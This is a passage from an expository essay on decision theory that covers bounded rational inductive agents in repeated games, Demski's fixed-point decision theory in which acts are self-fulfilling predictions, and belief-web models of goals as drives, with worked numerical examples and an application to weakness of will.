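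A test, unlike a random act, is at least part of the agent's ordinary decision procedure. If a BRIA applied for Demski and Garrabrant's security job and tested a hypothesis that recommends stealing, an interviewer who can run its program might foresee the theft and refuse to hire it. The hypothesis would then get the reward a predictable thief gets.

### Games between such agents

The last main theorem is about two BRIAs that play the same game repeatedly, each trying only to do well in the current round. It is called a folk theorem, after a family of game theory results about the wide range of outcomes possible in repeated play. A player's maximin reward is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. According to the theorem, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this on average, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily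 close to that pattern. Conversely, any BRIA whose hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies earns at least its maximin reward in the long run.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 0.7 and mutual defection 0.3, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Mutual cooperation pays more than the 0.3 a player can guarantee itself by defecting, so the theorem allows it. In the proof's construction, both players might always estimate 0.5. In 90% of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In the rest, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects, the move that hurts the tester most. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then gets only 0.3, so its record falls by 0.6 with each test. Each player earns at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average, so neither overestimates.

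Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's past moves, always ends in defection here, and so does learning to minimise regret. But the cooperation depends on a convenient pattern of tests, in which each player tries defection only when the other is defecting too. Neither therefore learns that defecting against a cooperator would pay 1. The theorem shows that such a pair of agents exists, but not that two separately designed agents would become such a pair. It also allows the pair to defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in 1%, since that pays 0.304. The theory therefore can't predict whether a given pair will mostly cooperate.

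### Whether the parts predict or bargain

Liu and Price separate a predictor from a chooser, but each of a BRIA's hypotheses does part of both jobs. A hypothesis recommends an act and predicts the reward for taking it, and if it wins the auction, the agent takes that act. Neither the hypotheses nor the agent needs a credence about which act the agent will take, so Spohn and Levi could accept all of this. It is easy to read the agent as divided, although Oesterheld and colleagues present the auction as a way of computing its choices, not as a theory of the self.

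A winning bid is both a bet and an act, the combination behind Levi's argument about the diner. This does no harm in the auction, because a bid is supposed to show how good the act is, not how likely it is. The auction also prevents a part from gaining influence just by predicting that its preferred act will be chosen, because a winning hypothesis loses money unless the act brings the reward it promised.

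Meulemans and colleagues' agents predict their own acts along with everything else. If the hypotheses these agents consider include the true description of the world, their predictions of one another become consistent. BRIAs can learn to cooperate without predicting their own acts, but only from rounds they have already played.

The bidding isn't really bargaining, because the hypotheses in the auction all earn the same reward and differ only in how they propose to get it. They make no concessions, and a hypothesis that loses the auction gets nothing from the winner. Ainslie's interests, by contrast, have different goals, and each gives up something to reach an agreement. Critch's shifting weights likewise carry out a contract between people with different utilities. If the diner's interests in health and pleasure bid against each other, someone would first have to decide how much of one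 is worth how much of the other, which is what a bargain between them would have to settle.

They also cannot carry out a plan together. Suppose the marathon runner gains nothing from training today but will gain a lot from running the race in the spring. A hypothesis that recommends training receives only today's reward, so it loses money on any bid above zero. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to describe an agent that does as well as possible in each separate choice.

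*Economy of Minds* (2026) extends bidding to sequences of steps, with the highest bidder acting at each step. If every bid is within 0.01 of the true long-run value of letting that bidder act, the winner's value is within 0.02 of the best available, because at worst the best bidder bid 0.01 too little and the winner 0.01 too much. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, these losses add up to at most 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2. This result would apply to the runner's training, but it assumes that bids already track long-run value. In the single-choice theory, the auction penalizes inflated promises as soon as the reward arrives. When the reward comes months later and depends on what other bidders have done in the meantime, it is harder to tell which bidder earned it.

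Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would also give the agent coherent beliefs, as logical induction does. A BRIA estimates only the rewards of the acts it takes, so it can learn to bet correctly on the digits of π without assigning a probability to any digit, and to take the $10 without ever predicting that it will.

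## Acts as predictions that make themselves true (2023 to 2026)

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes an agent that settles only on predictions, some of which come true because it made them. Such an agent is the opposite of a BRIA. Demski credits the idea mainly to Scott Garrabrant, who named it fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT.

The theory starts from cases in which a belief affects its own truth. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described one in 2013. A man is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If he is 60% sure, for example, his chance is 60%. Every credence is therefore accurate, so he has no reason based on accuracy to prefer one to another. But he wants to reach the other side, which is a reason to be certain he will.

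An ordinary Bayesian can't use that reason. She starts with a credence and revises it as evidence comes in, so she would need the luck to start out confident. Demski's agent starts instead with a map f. For each credence p that the agent might have in an event, f(p) is the chance the event would then have. (In full, the map takes a complete set of credences and returns another.) If the event doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, as with tomorrow's weather, f(p) is the same for every p. The agent then follows two rules:

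1. It may settle only on a fixed point, a credence for which f(p) = p.
2. If there are several fixed points, it settles on the one with the highest expected utility.

The first rule prevents the agent from believing whatever would be useful. Suppose confidence makes a student lazy, so that if her credence that she will pass an exam is p, her chance of passing is 1.4 − p, for any p of 0.4 or more. She would like a credence of 0.6, which would give her a chance of 0.8. But if she adopts 0.6 for that reason, her real credence is 0.8, which gives her a chance of only 0.6. She can keep only a credence of 0.7, because it equals the chance it gives her.

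A fixed point always exists if f has no jumps. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many credences at once. The map for the rebellious Bob jumps from 1 to 0 at a credence of 50% and never meets the line. Demski would have the agent use a continuous map instead, such as one that falls steadily from 1 at 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, with a fixed point at 0.5. That map is slightly wrong about Bob, who keeps his hand down at exactly 50%, but Demski regards the error as a limit on how well an agent can know itself.

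### A motor that reads the prediction

An agent with well-chosen credences still has to act. If a separate part used those credences to compare acts in the usual way, the agent would make two decisions, one about what to believe and one about what to do. Demski removes the second decision by connecting the agent's credences directly to its body.

Suppose a robot's motor reads the robot's credence p that the motor will turn, and then turns with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³:

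| Robot's credence that the motor will turn | Chance that it turns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 1 |

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If turning is worth 10 to the robot and staying still is worth 0, their expected utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The robot settles on 1, and the motor turns. If turning were worth −10, it would settle on 0 and stay still. It issues no command beyond its prediction in either case. Demski thinks of typing the way he thinks of a general choosing where to station troops. His fingers respond to what he expects them to type, and the troops respond to where the general expects them to go.

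Of the three fixed points, 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, and 1/2 repels them. If we start at 0.6 and apply the map repeatedly, we get 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. From 0.4 we get 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028. In general, a fixed point attracts if the slope of the map there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is 6p − 6p², which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 at 1/2.

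Skyrms's deliberator moves step by step towards an equilibrium, so where she ends up can depend on where she started. A FixDT agent compares all the fixed points and can choose the best one directly. In Pruss's case, with either $100 in A or $200 in B, "I will take A" and "I will take B" are both fixed points for an agent that knows the predictor is perfect. The FixDT agent picks the one worth $200, regardless of its record.

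In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's choice depends on whether its map links its own choice to its twin's. Suppose the payoffs are those from the game between two BRIAs (0.7 each for mutual cooperation and 0.3 each for mutual defection), and each twin cooperates with a probability equal to its own credence p that it will. If a twin's map sets the other's chance of cooperating equal to p, every p is a fixed point with an expected payoff of 0.3 + 0.4p, so the twin settles on p = 1 and cooperates. If its map treats the other's choice as independent, it defects. Demski considers this little better than what evidential decision theory offers, because nobody has shown that agents would learn to believe in the link. Twins who both doubt it will both defect, and they will then see nothing that corrects their doubt.

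### A false belief that hides a better one

Unless a designer supplies the right map, the agent has to learn which parts of the world respond to its predictions. It can't try out credences and observe the resulting chances, because it sees only whether the motor turned. Demski therefore imagines an agent that mixes several candidate maps and adjusts their weights according to results. If the robot's credence is 1/2 and one map gives 1/3, that map is pulling the credence down and should gain weight if the motor stays still.

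Such a mixture can combine separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose one map contains only the information that the chance of rain is 1/5, and another only that a match will be cancelled if and only if it rains. Each map changes credences that conflict with its information and leaves the others unchanged as far as possible. Whatever the maps' weights, the agent settles on a credence of 1/5 for rain and 1/5 for a cancelled match, provided it hasn't already ruled out any combination of the two events.

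But a false map can also remove a good fixed point. Suppose the robot wants the motor to turn, and has two maps. The true one is 3p² − 2p³. The false one puts the chance at p/2, halfway between the robot's credence and 0. If the false map has weight w, the robot's overall map is

(1 − w)(3p² − 2p³) + w × p/2.

With w = 0.1, the fixed points are 0, about 0.56 and about 0.94. The robot settles on 0.94, and the motor turns about 99% of the time, as the true map implies. The false map predicts only 47%, so it soon loses its weight. But if w starts above 0.2, the only fixed point is 0. The robot settles there and the motor never turns, as both maps predict. Neither map gains or loses weight, so the robot never learns that it could have turned the motor.

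This resembles the trader who blocks the $10 with bets that the market refunds. Demski thinks Oesterheld's work on decision markets may be the best remedy for that problem, but has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

Learning is easier near an attracting fixed point. At a credence of 0.9, the motor turns 97% of the time, so maps that push the credence higher gain weight on average. Near a repelling point, the evidence favours maps that move the credence away. At 0.55, for example, the motor turns 57% of the time, which counts against any map that pulls the credence back towards 0.5. Demski concludes, in a sketch rather than a proof, that an agent can perhaps learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones. This limitation matters because the best fixed point may be a repelling one. A robot that has to be unpredictable to an opponent might do best to turn its motor half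 the time, which it couldn't learn to do with this wiring.

One reader doubted that this is a fault in the theory, arguing that if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, nobody would be likely to find that out either. Demski accepted the comparison and said such difficulties count against FixDT only in the sense that one would be happier without them.

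The reader also proposed a way to find repelling points. The motor turns 43% of the time at a credence of 0.45 and 57% of the time at 0.55. A continuous map that pushes outwards on both sides must have a fixed point in between, so the agent could close in on it. But the agent can gather this evidence only by holding those two credences, and the first rule forbids any credence that is wrong according to the agent's own map. The reader answered that the agent could get there through a series of honest mistakes, using each wrong guess about the fixed point to make a better one. Demski thought that the map behind these guesses would not last. If weights work like money, a map that holds the credence at a repelling point is betting at fair odds, so it makes no profit on average and eventually goes broke.

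### Learning which lamp one controls

A reader's review of *FixDT* sees nothing wrong with restricting the agent to attracting fixed points, and sketches how it could then learn what it controls. In a version with lamps, an agent watches two lamps, each of which shows red or green at every step. It knows that it controls one lamp and that a fair coin controls the other, but not which is which. If its credence that its own lamp will show green is p, that lamp shows green with probability

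f(p) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2p − 1),

which has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1. The agent begins with equal weight on the two possibilities. If it wants green lights, it settles on these credences as the weights change:

| Weight on controlling the left lamp | Credence that the left lamp will show green | Credence that the right lamp will show green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
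| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Suppose it does control the left lamp. At first it expects both lamps to show green 68% of the time, but the left lamp does so 85% of the time and the right one 50%. The weight therefore shifts towards controlling the left lamp. This makes the agent more confident about that lamp, and its confidence gives it more control. It ends up with almost complete control of the left lamp and treats the right one as random, with a 50% chance of green.

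The same agent fails if the response is 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p − 1)³, which has an attracting fixed point at 1/2 and repelling ones at 0 and 1. While the agent has any doubt about which lamp it controls, its only fixed point is a credence of 1/2 for each lamp, so it has no alternative to choose. The sketch answers Demski's worry only if the agent's hypotheses already include the truth and its body responds in a convenient way.

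### Making the motor clever

A designer could try to ensure that the body responds conveniently. Demski uses the term "friendly actuators" for motors and other moving parts designed to be easy for the agent to learn to use. If the motor copies the robot's credence, so that f(p) = p, every credence is a fixed point but none attracts, and the robot has trouble learning to use the motor. With the cubic response just described, if the robot is 90% sure the motor will turn, the motor turns 76% of the time. If the robot keeps lowering its credence to match, the frequency falls to 57% and then to about 50%.

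His method for building them comes from active inference, the neuroscience theory that the brain moves the body by predicting that it will move. The motor could shift the robot's credence towards success before acting on it. If turning is the better act, the motor might move the credence halfway to certainty, so that f(p) = (1 + p)/2. A credence of 0.6 then rises to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the only fixed point is 1. The robot can't learn to keep such a motor still, but this does no harm as long as turning is the better act.

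A problem arises when the better act depends on the situation. If the motor drives the robot's wheels, turning may be best on an open road and worst at the edge of a cliff, so the motor needs information about where the robot is and how bad a fall would be. Demski objects that the motor then needs a decision theory of its own. The more strongly it favours good outcomes, the more of the desirable fixed points the robot can learn, so we might as well have the motor make the best decision given the robot's credences. This restores the usual division between a part that predicts and a part that chooses, which FixDT was supposed to remove.

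The agent might bias its own credences instead. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts help to cause them. Each week, about 5% more runs occur than it forecast. A forecast of 100 leads to 105, so its honest reporters keep raising their numbers. The executives tell them to publish 10% less than they expect. If they expect 100 and publish 90, about 95 runs follow, and the next honest forecast is lower.

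But the viewers may notice the discount and read 90 as 100, which would bring the number of runs back to 105. Demski also asks whether the published numbers are still probabilities, since the network is no longer optimizing them for accuracy. Whether the bias works depends on how the world detects the agent's credences. A motor wired to the published number would respond to the bias, but an audience that can work out the unbiased number might not.

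### Goals as confident predictions

Active inference treats goals as predictions too. The agent holds its credence in what it wants artificially high, and its other credences adjust, including those that move the body. A June 2026 model of agents as webs of beliefs builds on this idea and is meant to repair it. In a belief web, each credence should fit those near it, but the whole set need not be consistent. An act is a credence that comes true because something outside the web, such as the nervous system, responds to it.

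The model's author gives the example of someone who hopes to win a race next month. Her credence that she will train is self-fulfilling, and she raises her credence in winning to 0.28:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that she will win if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Credence that she will win if she doesn't train | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Credence that she will win | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Credence that she will train | 0.25 | 0.75 |

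Rabinowicz's formula gives (0.28 − 0.04) / (0.36 − 0.04) = 0.75 for the last figure. The strong thesis rules out the 0.12 while she is deciding whether to train, but in this model she decides by changing the 0.12.

The author finds two faults in the method. First, if the agent wants to win and nothing counts against training, she should train for certain, yet the method gives 0.75, a by-product of the numbers she started with. Second, no act can match a goal that she sets too high. A credence of 0.5 in winning would require a credence of about 1.44 in training, which is impossible, so she would have to change her other beliefs, for instance by persuading herself that training works better than it does.

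The proposed repair replaces the fixed goal with a force, called a drive, that pulls the credence in the goal upwards. Her evidence about racing anchors her credences of 0.36 and 0.04, but almost nothing anchors her credence that she will train, since any value she gives it comes true. The drive can therefore move that credence to 1 while barely changing the others. If the drive is strong enough to raise the 0.36 to 0.37, she trains and is slightly too hopeful about the race. A drive a tenth as strong would raise it only to 0.361, and she would still train. The author suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives approach zero strength, and credits the idea to a researcher known as Davidad.

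In that limit, the balance between drives can reproduce an ordinary expected-utility calculation. The runner might have a drive of strength 10 towards winning and another of strength 2 towards a comfortable month, which she will have only if she doesn't train. Training adds 0.32 to her chance of winning, so the first drive pulls her towards it with a force of 3.2 and the second pulls her away with a force of 2. She trains, as she would if she maximised expected utility and assigned 10 to winning and 2 to a comfortable month.

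This works less well when two acts are useful only together. Suppose she has to enter the race as well as train for it, and entering is unpleasant too. For simplicity, let the drive to win have strength 1 and the drive against each chore strength 0.05, and treat her credences about the two chores as independent. The pull towards training is then 0.32 times her credence that she will enter, minus 0.05, and the pull towards entering depends on training in the same way. If both credences start at 0.25, each pull is 0.03 upwards, and she ends up doing both. If both start at 0.1, each pull is about 0.02 downwards, and she does neither, although doing both would be better by 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22.

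The author admits that a belief web may get stuck like this, and tentatively suggests that it might escape if it could explore hypothetical situations without its present beliefs interfering. A FixDT agent would choose the better fixed point, but it would first have to find them all. With thirty yes-or-no acts, there could be more than a billion fixed points. The author also objects that choosing the maximum this way brings back difficulties like the five-and-ten problem.

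Belief webs have their own difficulty with acts that are only signs of what one wants. The author thinks they seem to follow evidential decision theory. A drive towards having a healthy heart could produce the behaviour that Quattrone and Tversky found in their cold-water experiment, so the model may be better as a description of people than as a guide for them.

### What is left of the choosing part

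FixDT can be read as dividing the agent into a predicting part and a choosing part, even though the robot's credence that the motor will turn is both a forecast and a command. The map and the first rule belong to the predicting part, which excludes any credence that would turn out wrong. The second rule belongs to the choosing part, which compares fixed points by expected utility and so picks a prediction instead of an act. Demski does not divide the agent this way, so this is only an interpretation.

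On this reading, the agent comes close to satisfying the strong thesis. Before it settles, it has no credence about whether the motor will turn, only a map of what would follow from each credence, much as Levi's deliberator has only conditional credences about her acts. It then acquires the credence and makes the choice in a single step. Like Joyce's deliberator, a FixDT agent may set its record aside when it picks a fixed point, but it needs the record to learn the map.

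The marathon runner's case shows why the map from prediction to chance matters. Suppose she made all her past resolutions fully expecting to fail, and kept 30% of them, but would keep 80% if she were certain of success. Suppose also that when she gives herself a probability p of succeeding, her actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5p. If she accepts the bookmaker's 0.3, she underestimates herself, because her chance is then 0.45. If she is certain she will succeed, she overestimates herself, because her chance is only 0.8. Her prediction matches her chance only at 0.6. Since this is the only fixed point, the second rule makes no difference here, and she can't make herself a reliable runner by believing that she is one.

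A belief web has no separate part that compares options. The drives compare them, and the anchors keep the web accurate. The difference between predicting and choosing becomes a difference between these two kinds of force. Unless the drives are vanishingly weak, what the agent wants will slightly distort what it believes.

### Failing to do what one judges best

If acts are predictions, a person can judge that an act is best and still not do it, because she doesn't expect to. In the belief-web model, her judgement is only one influence on the prediction, alongside her habits, memories of earlier failures and view of what sort of person she is. Its author gives the example of a former alcoholic who builds an identity around being sober and celebrates each milestone. The identity supports the prediction that he will refuse the next drink. The author also thinks this helps explain why people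 are so sensitive to criticism, since accepting it could weaken predictions that their behaviour depends on.

Small differences in these influences can then have large effects. Suppose Professor Procrastinate's record supports a credence of 0.2 that he will write the review, his judgement that he should write it pushes that credence towards 1, and his conduct responds to his credence as the robot's motor does. If the record has 60% of the weight, his credence starts at 0.52, and repeated rounds of adjustment raise it to 1. If the record has 70%, his credence starts at 0.44 and falls to 0, even though he still judges that he should write the review.

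An agent that followed FixDT perfectly, with a true map, would not have this problem, because it would go straight to the credence of 1. *On decision-prediction fixed points* concludes that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself, and that someone who could predict herself well enough would not suffer from it. For example, a person who thinks she is competent will work to improve and may become competent, while one who thinks she is incompetent may stop trying. Either belief can come true, so she should choose the more productive one.

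A reader objected that someone may know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else. The reader models a person as two agents sharing a body. One does the talking and sincerely wants to get things done, while the other likes lying in bed and controls at least some of what the body does. In this model, predicting the pair's behaviour doesn't change it. The reply was that a correct decision procedure would choose the best act, so predicting its behaviour would lead to that act. Someone then asked how such a procedure turns two agents into one.

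The objection seems right about anyone whose body doesn't respond to her predictions. Suppose the part that likes lying in bed gets up at six on one morning in ten, whatever the talking part predicts. The map is then flat, and its only fixed point is 0.1. Predicting "I will get up at six" doesn't make it true, and FixDT allows her only the belief that she will probably stay in bed. She would do better to put the alarm clock across the room, as Strotz's planner might, than to work on her confidence.
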